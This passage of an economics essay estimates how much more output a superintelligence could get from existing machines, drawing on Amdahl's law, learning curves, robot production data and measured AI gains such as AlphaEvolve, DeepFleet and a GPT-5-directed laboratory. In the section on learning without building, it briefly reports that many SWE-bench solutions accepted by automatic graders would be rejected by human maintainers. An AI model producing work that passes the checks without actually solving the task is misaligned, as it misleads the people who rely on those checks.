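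The other reason is that many of Jones's weak links are cognitive tasks, such as deciding which matrix to invert, that a superintelligence could do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, income explodes if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, but only around 2060, after machines have taken over the last weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario, because it predicts earlier automation. They disagree mostly about when AI will be able to do various jobs. The multiplier m is defined for a world that already has a superintelligence, so only the physical weak links matter for it.

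### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discussed the same problem in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. He listed five things that can limit the returns:

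- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow at a certain rate, so some experiments take a fixed time.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and their unwillingness to change, as with clinical trials.
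- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects these factors to limit progress heavily at first and less over time, as AI finds ways around all of them except the physical laws. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, research would speed up tenfold if about a tenth of the time went on steps that AI couldn't shorten and everything else became nearly instant. But his prediction covers several years of research, during which laboratories would also get new instruments, so it isn't an estimate of m on existing hardware.

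He doesn't seem to have withdrawn anything from the list. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which is mainly about risks, repeats his earlier description of powerful AI, including the caveat that the response time of the physical world may limit it.

### More hypotheses than tests

Slow experiments and missing data matter more as ideas become easier to produce. If AI came up with hypotheses faster than laboratories could test them, testing would replace thinking as the bottleneck.

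A backlog of ideas can be useful if somebody can tell which ones are good. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a month will learn more by picking the best ten from a thousand ideas than by running the only ten it has. Better selection makes each experiment more valuable, though no faster, and requires no new equipment. The maximum gain depends on how often tests fail now. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, so a superintelligence that could perfectly predict which drugs would be approved would get about ten times as many from the same number of trials.

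But nobody knows how much of that failure could be predicted from existing data. If the missing knowledge is how the human body reacts to a new molecule, a trial may be the only way to get it.

### Moving workers to the remaining tasks

Binder responds to the bottleneck argument by saying that workers freed by automation can move to the tasks that still need people. If people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone who used to do the other 19 tasks can switch to that one. He thinks someone will probably have automated the last task too by then.

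Binder's figure of 20 is Amdahl's ceiling, since 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. He therefore accepts the arithmetic and finds the ceiling high enough. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy shows that the gain depends heavily on whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If machines take over half the tasks in a process and the people who did them stop working, the other half takes as long as before and the process doesn't speed up. If those people retrain and help with the rest, the process takes half the time.

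Besiroglu answered that AI could raise output by one or two orders of magnitude even if it could never do 25 per cent of tasks. Amdahl's law would allow only a factor of 4. The difference comes from substitution. In a model like Jones and Tonetti's, where all tasks start out equally important and workers equally good at each, the ceiling is

(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

once machines do their tasks without limit and all the workers have moved to the rest. For s = 0.25, this gives 4 if σ is zero, 7 if σ is 0.3, 10 if it is 0.4 and about 100 if it is 0.7. Besiroglu's range therefore requires tasks to replace one another rather more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume.

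None of these large figures applies to fixed hardware. Machines have to do the other 19 tasks at 20 times the scale, which Binder's economy achieves by building more machines. In the gearbox factory, 20 times as many workers at the last task would soon be waiting for the fifty machine tools.

A weaker version of the reply does hold. Suppose 50 of the factory's 200 staff do planning, purchasing and paperwork. A superintelligence can do that work without new equipment in the factory, so the 50 could move to the shop floor, raising the number of people working on gearboxes from 150 to 200. Output could rise by up to a third, provided machines now stand idle for lack of workers.

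### Raw materials

More output usually takes more ore, oil and timber. Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that shortages of these would cap growth, because people got round past shortages by using materials more efficiently, switching to substitutes and getting better at mining. He also notes that in recent centuries, societies have spent only a minority of their income on obtaining raw materials. If materials had been a tight bottleneck, people would have spent far more on them.

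Binder puts mining at about 1 per cent of US output. Even if ore became ten times as costly to extract, mining would take only about a tenth of output. Oil is the only resource he expects to run truly short, and an economy could replace it with electricity, though growth would be slower.

One commenter thought Davidson's argument needed numbers. The world economy has grown by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 over the past 10,000 years. Given that record, it would be surprising if shortages stopped the next tenfold increase, but less surprising if they stopped the next thousandfold one. The commenter added that a shortage of good land did hold populations back for most of history. Davidson agreed that other inputs can't easily replace raw materials, but still expected that a larger economy could spend more on getting them.

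Spending more on extracting raw materials means opening new mines, which isn't possible when hardware is fixed. American mines could produce only about 1.18 times as much at full capacity. Davidson's points about using materials more efficiently and, to some extent, switching to substitutes still apply. For example, the same steel would go about twice as far if beams were no stronger than each building needs. Together with the extra ore, that allows a factor of about 2.4. The history of growth is therefore good evidence that raw materials won't stop an industrial explosion, but it isn't evidence for a large multiplier with existing mines.

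### Ways around a slow step

People who expect very large multipliers often reply that a superintelligence would redesign the process to avoid slow steps. Computer scientists have done something similar with programs subject to Amdahl's law. In 1988 John Gustafson reported that he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had made programs run more than 1,000 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. They did it by giving the computer larger problems. Amdahl's law still held, but s, the fraction of the work that the processors couldn't share, was much smaller in these problems.

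Amodei's examples of ways around his limiting factors differ in how much new hardware they need. Scientists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and many laboratories could do this with the equipment they have. Governments could make clinical trials less bureaucratic without buying anything. But physicists who lack data would need a bigger particle accelerator, which takes years to build.

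A factory can also redesign its product. If a new gearbox needs a third as much cutting, the machine tools can make three times as many. But the factory may then reach another limit. If the hardening furnace is already running at 80 per cent of capacity and each gearbox still needs as much furnace time as before, output can rise by only a quarter. The superintelligence could then choose a steel that needs no hardening and look for the next limit.

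Each redesign of this kind is plausible, and people find such improvements all the time, but a large multiplier needs one for every machine the product requires. To make 100 times as many gearboxes with the same equipment, the factory would have to cut the time each gearbox spends on every such machine to about a hundredth, or somewhat less sharply if the machines had idle hours to use. A new factory avoids this problem because its designers can leave out the slow machines or install more of them.

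## Whether superintelligence learns more from each unit built

The first factory that a superintelligence designs will probably not be its best. People usually make a new product badly and expensively at first, and improve as they make more of it. The number of machines a superintelligence has to build before it can build them well therefore partly determines how quickly a modest gain on existing hardware becomes a large one on new hardware.

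### How a learning curve works

The usual learning curve, Wright's law, takes its name from Theodore Wright, who proposed it for aeroplanes in 1936. As a formula,

c = B x^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, x is the number built so far, B is a constant, and w measures how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost halves after 1/w doublings.

Suppose the thousandth robot costs $100,000 and w is 1/3. The 2,000th then costs about $79,000, the 4,000th $63,000 and the 8,000th $50,000. Each halving of the cost takes three doublings of the number built, which means 7,000 more robots for the first halving and another 56,000 for the second. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that the cost of Ford's Model T followed this law quite well.

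In Forethought's model, robots that cost half as much to make multiply twice as fast, so the steepness of the curve determines how quickly growth accelerates.

### How many doublings halve the cost

Forethought found no trustworthy curve for robots, so it collected figures from other industries. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) is its main source for manufactured goods and covers 62 technologies over periods of 10 to 39 years. The last column below comes from the exponents in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which uses mostly the same database.

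| Sector | Doublings to halve cost, according to Forethought | Examples from the 2017 exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | Transistors 1.2, memory chips 1.5 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Hard disks 1.1, laser diodes 3.7 |
| Energy | 2–10 | Geothermal 1.1, solar panels 2.6, wind turbines 14 |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Isopropyl alcohol 0.6, polystyrene 6.1 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Black-and-white televisions 2.7 |
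| Agriculture | 2–10 | none comparable |
| Whole economy | 3 | none comparable |
| Robots | 1 | none (the investment firm ARK Invest gives no raw data) |

The figures for manufactured goods agree fairly well, apart from some outliers, but the figure of 0.2 for chips doesn't match the 2017 data. It would mean that each doubling of production made chips 32 times cheaper, whereas in those data each doubling cut the cost of a transistor by about 45 per cent.

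The 0.2 measures research, not production. It comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They count researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, as Clancy explains in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. In a 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that chip research grew about 7 per cent a year and chip density 35 per cent. Dividing 7 by 35 gives 0.2, so research has to double 0.2 times for each doubling of density.

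The figures for agriculture and the whole economy also measure research. Forethought says so in a footnote and assumes that research on robots will double whenever the number of robots does. That may be reasonable for robots, but it means that 0.2 and 1.2 measure different things. Forethought's overall range of one to five doublings still holds after the correction, because Forethought had already set the chip figure aside as an outlier.

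### Whether practice causes the fall in cost

Cost may fall as production grows even if production isn't the cause. Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas by using data up to a past date to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, but a version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If production rises and cost falls by steady percentages each year, a graph of cost against production looks like learning even if only time matters.

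An industrial explosion would separate the effects of production from those of time, because it would squeeze decades of production into a few years. The Second World War did something similar. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production, which soared and then fell back for reasons that had little to do with cost. For example, Ford's output of one model of armoured car peaked in September 1943, but the labour hours per car kept falling afterwards.

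Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in cost across more than 500 products to experience and half to the passage of time. If that split holds elsewhere, a product whose cost used to halve with every three doublings would need nearly six doublings when production grows very fast. The half that came with time probably includes ideas from other industries and general research, which a superintelligence might also speed up.

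### A shifted curve or a steeper one

In a comment on Forethought's note, Kokotajlo said he expected superintelligence to need fewer doublings than people do, because it would learn faster and depend less on experiments and hands-on experience. This would make the curve steeper.

Davidson's intuition was that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit. It would then learn as much from building ten billion robots as people would from building 100 billion. Cost would drop sharply once, when the superintelligence took over, and then again fall by the usual percentage with each doubling of the number built.

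The table shows both cases. People need three doublings of cumulative production to halve the cost. On Davidson's curve, superintelligence learns ten times as much as people would from each new robot, but only what people learned from the robots already built. Kokotajlo gave no figure, so his column uses an assumed 1.5 doublings.

| Growth in the number built | Times cheaper, people | Times cheaper, Davidson | Times cheaper, Kokotajlo |
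|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 9-fold | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 100 | 215 | 10,000 |

Davidson's robots are cheaper at first, but the two cost curves cross when production has grown ninefold, and Kokotajlo's robots are 46 times cheaper once it has grown a millionfold. Davidson objected to this divergence because he saw no reason for the superintelligence's advantage in learning per robot to keep rising. People would need to increase production a millionfold to get the cost reduction that the steeper curve gives after a thousandfold increase, so the superintelligence would be learning 1,000 times as much from each robot. After a millionfold increase, it would be learning a million times as much.

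The disagreement affects dates less than the table suggests. A hundredfold gain takes 4.3 years on the human curve, 2.2 on Davidson's and 2.1 on Kokotajlo's, assuming that the number of robots doubles in a year at first, growth speeds up smoothly as they get cheaper, and there are no building delays or worn-out robots. (The earlier estimate of six years for people was longer mainly because it raised the growth rate in steps.) The first few doublings take most of the time, and Davidson's curve is ahead during them. By the time Kokotajlo's steeper curve is far ahead, each doubling takes only weeks or days. The curves differ much more in the number of robots needed, which must grow a thousandfold on Kokotajlo's curve and about a hundred-thousandfold on Davidson's.

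### Ten-year-olds and plateaus

Kokotajlo tested the idea of a single shift by asking about less intelligent builders. Suppose wealthy parents paid a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to make robots. If intelligence only shifts the curve, the children would eventually match Tesla's price and quality, though they might need to build ten times as many robots. Their robots at a million a year would be as good and as cheap as Tesla's were at 100,000 a year.

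Davidson thought they would more likely get stuck. They might never make a working robot, or never get its price below some enormous sum, however much they practiced. By analogy, people might stop improving at a point that a superintelligence would pass, even if both followed the same learning curve until then.

Kokotajlo replied that a plateau produces the extreme ratios Davidson had found implausible, because builders who are stuck can't catch up however much more they produce. He also gave examples in which understanding replaces trial and error. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds the required load on the first attempt, while an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Davidson liked these examples and conceded that a superintelligence might find new ways to organise research and learn 10,000 times as much per unit as people, either in one jump or gradually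 enough to look like a steeper curve.

The historical data are poor evidence about plateaus, because the 2017 study started with technologies that had improved significantly and would have left out any whose cost had stopped falling. The data for many of its chemicals also cover less than tenfold growth in total production, while Forethought's appendix extends its curves over billionfold growth. Of the study's 51 technologies, only transistors and memory chips have data covering a range that wide.

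That extrapolation gives doubling times from a few days down to less than a second. If Binder's energy limit of ten days is even roughly right, the shortest are impossible and every curve has to flatten eventually. Davidson expected each technology to have its own plateau. Research into a new approach could get past that plateau, until technology reached the ultimate physical limits.

Kokotajlo also predicted that car companies would have curves with different slopes. Davidson agreed that slopes could differ for a while but expected them to converge in the long run. The closest evidence is a 1945 study of wartime shipbuilding, cited by Lafond and colleagues, which found that the rate of cost reduction differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. Some organisations evidently learn faster than others, as Kokotajlo expected, but the war was too short to show whether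 the yards' rates would have converged.

### Learning without building

A superintelligence could also learn from research, simulation and better-chosen tests. Research already produces some of the improvement that seems, on a learning curve, to come from practice. Lafond and colleagues cite evidence that technologies improve significantly before anyone sells them. In the chemical industry, cost followed production most closely where companies had run research projects on the process itself.

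Better tests can save a lot of building. Suppose one of 1,000 design changes has made a robot's arm shake. Undoing the changes one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. An engineer who undoes half of them, sees whether the shaking stops, and keeps halving the group that contains the fault needs only ten. But to show from test results alone that fewer than one joint in 10,000 is faulty, with 95 per cent confidence, a factory must test about 30,000 joints and find no faults. A superintelligence could test fewer only if it already understood what causes the faults.

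Fast growth makes some lessons harder to learn. If the total number of robots built doubles every month, half of them are less than a month old, and nobody has seen how those robots wear after two years. Engineers can run a joint day and night under a heavy load to age it faster, but they may miss faults caused by rust or slow chemical change.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI cannot learn most things without practice in the real world. He disputes the idea that AI systems in a data centre could improve themselves into a general superintelligence. For most tasks, he argues, people have recorded plenty of advice but few examples of the work itself. He is fairly confident, for example, that no AI company has data that would show much about which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Learning far more from each piece of data does not help an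 AI with a task it has no data on.

Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because an AI with no access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving at the task or only at the simulation. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. Some information, such as what customers will choose to buy, also doesn't exist until people act. Reed makes a similar objection to the idea that AI could learn on the job once it left the data centre. To develop a good method of learning, it would first need a varied set of real problems to try it on.

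These arguments apply to some factory problems more than others. Engineers know the strength of steel and the laws of motion well enough to simulate much of a gearbox before cutting any metal. They know less about friction and wear, and much less about which new products people will want. A superintelligence that already runs factories has the practice Reed says it needs, because it gets data from every machine on whether the parts came out right. So his argument is better evidence against a near-perfect first design than against a superintelligence learning ten times as much from each unit.

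### How fast robot output has grown

A learning curve relates cost to the amount produced, so a forecaster also has to estimate how fast production can grow. Epoch AI's 2026 study found very different growth rates for different kinds of robot.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
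| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

The rate for humanoids is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. The four-legged robots are a better guide to how fast production of a useful new machine can grow.

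Epoch AI also studied sudden jumps in demand. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the most comparable cases, such jumps multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. With a similar increase, output would double in 5 to 8 months for four-legged robots and in 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. Humans managed production in these cases, and Epoch AI assumes they would also manage robot production.

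Epoch AI thinks yearly output of humanoids could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. If the total number built grows from about 20,000 to 5 million over that period, or roughly eight doublings, a robot that costs $100,000 at the start would end up costing about $16,000 on the human curve, $7,300 on Davidson's and $2,500 on Kokotajlo's. Even the lowest figure is not absurd, since simple four-legged robots already sell for about $1,600.

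Little of that learning could happen at first. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although an American car plant can switch products in six to ten months. Until new or converted factories open, a superintelligence would have to learn mostly from tests, simulations and the few robots that existing factories can make.

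## What present AI has gained from fixed equipment

AI systems already direct some computers, robots and laboratories, so we can measure part of the multiplier. Few measurements exist so far, and most come from companies that built or bought the AI.

### Computers and warehouses

The smallest gain comes from Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an AI agent that writes programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go into the next round. One of the resulting programs helps to assign jobs to machines in the data centres. If one job takes all of a machine's memory, the machine's spare processors sit idle, so better assignment gets more work from the same hardware. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the program had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing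 worldwide, which is an m of 1.007 against a scheduler that expert engineers had already tuned.

We can't tell from the figure how much waste is left. AlphaEvolve has recovered most of it if poor assignment had been wasting 1 per cent of Google's computing, but only about a fourteenth if it had been wasting 10 per cent.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed larger gains. Google's Spanner database now writes 20 per cent less data to storage for each request, so disks that were fully busy with writes could handle 1.25 times as many requests. The haulage and warehousing company FM Logistic found routes 10.4 per cent more efficient than its previous, heavily optimised ones. This saves over 15,000 kilometres a year, which implies that the routes totalled only about 150,000 kilometres, roughly what one busy long-haul lorry drives in a year.

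Amazon reports a similar figure for its warehouse robots, on a much larger scale. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that coordinates its million robots, and said the model would cut their travel time by 10 per cent. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes the 10 per cent as an estimate, so it may be a forecast rather than a measured result. If the robots did nothing but travel, each could make 1.11 times as many trips, equivalent to adding about 110,000 robots. The number of orders shipped would rise by less than 11 per cent, because people and other machines still have to pick and pack the goods.

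Some large improvements in AI performance have almost no effect on output. A grid operator has to decide how much each power station should generate without overloading any line. AlphaEvolve improved an AI model for finding workable answers to this problem, raising its success rate from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. Operators already had slower ways to find workable answers, so the main gain from this sixfold improvement is less computing, not six times as much electricity.

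### Cooling and distillation

AI has also controlled some equipment directly. In 2018 DeepMind engineers reported that an AI running the cooling in Google's data centres saved about 12 per cent of the cooling energy at first and about 30 per cent nine months later. The same pumps and cooling towers therefore provided 1.4 times as much cooling per unit of energy as under the earlier controls. If cooling takes a tenth of a site's electricity, a 30 per cent saving in cooling energy leaves enough power for only about 1.03 times as much computing.

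DeepMind later tried a similar system in two commercial facilities and reported savings of 9 and 13 per cent. These are smaller than the savings at Google, even though few buildings have engineers as good as Google's to tune them. Ordinary buildings may also have fewer sensors, or fewer settings that an AI can change.

The Japanese controls company Yokogawa has tested AI on a chemical plant's distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Operators had been setting some of its valves by hand because conventional automatic control could not set them well enough. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the column used 40 per cent less steam under AI control than under manual control. That is a multiplier of 1.67 in product per unit of steam, not in total output.

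### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

The most detailed case is an experiment in cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-up cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-5 choose the mixtures for an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months.

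The best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, which came from another research group. The ratio is 1.65, but it counts only ingredient costs. The yield in the same kind of small tube rose from 2.39 to 3.04 grams a litre, so m is 1.27 when measured by protein per tube.

GPT-5's share of the cost saving is smaller than it looks. Multiplying each cost per gram by its yield gives the cost of a litre of mixture, which fell from about $1,676 to $1,283. About five sixths of that fall came from using less lysate and DNA, which make up most of the cost. The laboratory's standard procedure fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 did not choose them. With the old spending on lysate and DNA and the new yield, the protein would have cost about $530 a gram, and the gain would have been a factor of 1.3. This slightly understates GPT-5's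 contribution, since its recipes had to produce a higher yield from less lysate.

Ginkgo's staff also helped with the yield by improving the lysate and switching to a different DNA design halfway through. At the same point, GPT-5 got internet access and a copy of the paper with the record recipe. Nobody gave a human team or an ordinary optimisation program the same robots and the same number of tests, so we can't say how much better GPT-5 was than the alternatives.

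The vessel matters too. In plates with 384 tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, one of the new recipes yielded 0.72 grams a litre, 2.9 times the old recipe's estimated 0.25, though the new recipe's results varied widely. The recipe with the lowest cost per gram in tubes yielded only 0.29 grams a litre in the plates. A recipe tuned for tubes evidently left more room for improvement in plates.

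The choice of baseline can be even more misleading. One commercial kit's list price works out to $800,000 per gram of protein, about 1,900 times GPT-5's $422. Smith and colleagues warn that the two prices aren't comparable, because one is a retail price and the other covers only ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also notes that the results cover one protein and one type of cell-free system, and that the work needed human oversight.

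The table gives a rough multiplier for each case.

| Equipment held fixed | Baseline | Measured by | Result | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Tuned scheduler | Google | 0.7% of computing recovered | 1.007 |
| Disks under the Spanner database | Earlier storage rules | Google | 20% less data written per request | up to 1.25 |
| Amazon's warehouse robots | Unspecified | Amazon | 10% less travel time | up to 1.11 in trips |
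| FM Logistic's routes | Heavily optimised routes | FM Logistic and Google | 10.4% more efficient | about 1.1 |
| Google's cooling systems | Earlier controls | Google | 30% less energy | 1.4 in cooling, about 1.03 in computing |
| Cooling in two commercial facilities | Usual controls | DeepMind and partners | 9% and 13% less energy | 1.10 and 1.15 in cooling |
| Distillation column | Manual control | Yokogawa | 40% less steam | 1.67 per unit of steam |
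| Ginkgo's laboratory | Best published recipe | OpenAI and Ginkgo | $698 a gram cut to $422 | 1.65 in cost, 1.27 in yield |

Most gains in physical output are multipliers of about 1 to 1.3. The larger figures are mostly for savings in energy or ingredients, which raise output only where those are scarce.

### Work that needs only computing

Gains are often much larger when the work is calculation. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest AI models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, made its models of the forces between atoms run about four times as fast. If both companies used the same chips as before, these are multipliers of 2 and about 4.

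As in chess, a better program can often reach the same answer with far fewer calculations. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a given chip would do 81 times as much useful AI work after four years. People did much of the research behind this trend, and they tested their ideas on a growing number of chips. The trend is therefore evidence of how much more work a chip can do with better software, but only partly evidence of what AI has contributed.

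Even in computing, a large gain on one step can be a small gain overall. AlphaEvolve sped up a type of matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which shortened the training by only 1 per cent. Amdahl's law implies that this step had taken about 5 per cent of the training time.

One AlphaEvolve result comes closer to a large multiplier on a physical machine. AlphaEvolve suggested sequences of operations for Google's Willow quantum processor that had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimised ones. Google DeepMind says this made complex molecular simulations possible on the chip. Suppose errors occur at random and used to average five per run. The chance of an error-free run is then e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent. If the average falls to 0.5, the chance rises to e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent, and the same chip produces 90 times as many error-free runs.

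If runs averaged only half an error to begin with, the same tenfold improvement would raise the share of error-free runs from 61 to 95 per cent, a factor of 1.6. As with the hundred-step products discussed earlier, better direction helps most where nearly every attempt fails, and most factories long ago stopped making products that fail so often or never made them.

### Faster AI research

AI research also depends mainly on computing, and the evaluation group METR has measured how much faster it now goes at one company. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of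 roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. He also reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

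This factor of 2 is a speed-up in AI research, not a utility multiplier, because it measures how fast models' scores rise rather than how much a fixed set of machines produces. Anthropic's computing power also kept growing during the period, although METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

We can get a little closer to m by separating the inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, does so in her essay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve both because companies use more computing power and because they find better methods. Call these two contributions c and s. If c stays the same while total progress doubles, then s must grow by a factor k, where

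c + k s = 2 (c + s), so k = 2 + c/s

Cotra suggests that k is perhaps 2.5 to 3, which means c was between s/2 and s. She then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the measured speed-up.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of their product, then making progress k = 2 to 3 times faster with the same computers takes k², or 4 to 9, times as much research work. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra estimates about 10 times, although she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

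If we treat the experimental computers as the machines and better methods as the output, k is the nearest thing to m, at 2 to 3. The computers limit the gain, so a tenfold increase in thinking produces only about three times as many discoveries. But this result follows from the square root that Cotra assumed, so it isn't independent evidence about bottlenecks. And k partly reflects a larger workforce of AI researchers, which belongs in L.

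### The whole economy

If AI had greatly improved the use of existing machines, total factor productivity should be rising fast. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". He also estimates that building data centres has raised US output by 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Neither estimate is evidence about m, because both measure the extra spending caused by the boom and leave out any gain in productivity.

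In July, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. That would be an m of about 1.005 for the whole economy. In the same article, Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, calculated that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026, meaning that the same equipment and workers were producing less.

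Carollo and colleagues also find only small effects on total productivity so far, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their equipment and workers.

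That adjustment is sensible for most purposes, because firms run their machines harder when demand is strong. But if AI found work for idle machines, the adjustment would subtract that gain along with the effects of ordinary demand, so an estimate of m could miss part of AI's contribution. US industry still runs below its long-run average rate, though, so AI doesn't yet seem to be filling much idle capacity.

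We would expect small totals when few firms use AI well. Carollo and colleagues report that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Furman guesses that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to use AI and made significant gains, while some others have become less productive because their staff spend so much time experimenting. An increase of half a per cent could come from a 10 per cent gain in a twentieth of the economy, or from a 1 per cent gain in half of it. We can't tell which from the total, so it does little to answer Noah Smith's question about why such capable AI has changed so little.

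### Floors and ceilings

A superintelligence could exceed all of these results, because the systems behind them are much weaker and their owners let them change very little. DeepFleet chooses routes for robots but can't move the shelves, and GPT-5 chose ingredients but not the amount of lysate. A superintelligence in charge of the whole warehouse or laboratory could change all of these at once.

If careful measurement shows that a weak AI can get 1.1 times as much from some equipment, a superintelligence could get at least that much from the same equipment. This minimum applies only to that equipment, and we can't multiply the minimums for different machines together.

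The choice of cases biases the figures in both directions. Companies announce their successes and rarely mention abandoned projects, which makes AI look better than it is. AlphaEvolve also needs an automatic score for every attempt, so its users pick problems that a computer can test thousands of times. Many factory problems, such as getting night-shift workers to report faults, are harder to score.

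However, the first users of AI tend to have equipment that experts have already tuned for years. A gain of 0.7 per cent over Google's scheduler is weak evidence of what AI could gain in a workshop whose machines achieve only 60 per cent of their planned output. Forethought's case for a multiplier of about 10 depends on bringing average firms up to the level of the best, and hardly any of these cases test that. The commercial cooling systems come closest to testing it, and their gains of 1.10 and 1.15 give Forethought's case little support.

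Some problems have a provable limit on how much their solutions can be improved. For many routing problems, a computer can calculate a length that no route can be shorter than, and good programs often find routes within a few per cent of it. If FM Logistic's new routes are that close, even a superintelligence could shorten them only slightly. To save much more, it would have to change the problem, for instance by storing goods nearer to customers.

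The results also do little to settle whether m is nearer 2 or 100. People who expect 2 would predict small gains from today's AI, and so would people who expect 100 to come from new hardware. The results count most against the view that existing machines contain large gains which any clever newcomer would find quickly, because present AI is already very good at searching through thousands of options and has mostly found gains of 10 to 30 per cent on physical equipment.

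### Testing successive models

Results from several successively better models would be more informative than any single result. Suppose three successive models run the same gearbox factory and achieve multipliers of 1.10, 1.15 and 1.175. Each improvement is half the previous one, and if that continues, the multiplier will never exceed 1.20. If the models instead achieve 1.10, 1.21 and 1.33, each adds another 10 per cent, and the results show no sign of a limit. If output also varied by 5 per cent from month to month for other reasons, three results would not be enough to tell these patterns apart, so the test would need many factories or a long run.

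For a fair comparison, each model would have to start with the same machines, staff and data. Google's cooling system went from saving 12 per cent to 30 per cent as it gathered more data, so a later model that inherited an earlier one's records would seem more capable than it was. Similarly, a newer model could start from the Ginkgo experiment's best recipes, which are now public, so a fair repetition would need a process with no published results.

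The test should also include a good human team and a standard optimisation program, each given the same number of trials. The human team's results would show how much of the gain comes from having enough competent attention. If a model far beyond the best engineers got no more from the machines than a model at their level, m relative to human-level AI would be close to 1 for that kind of factory.

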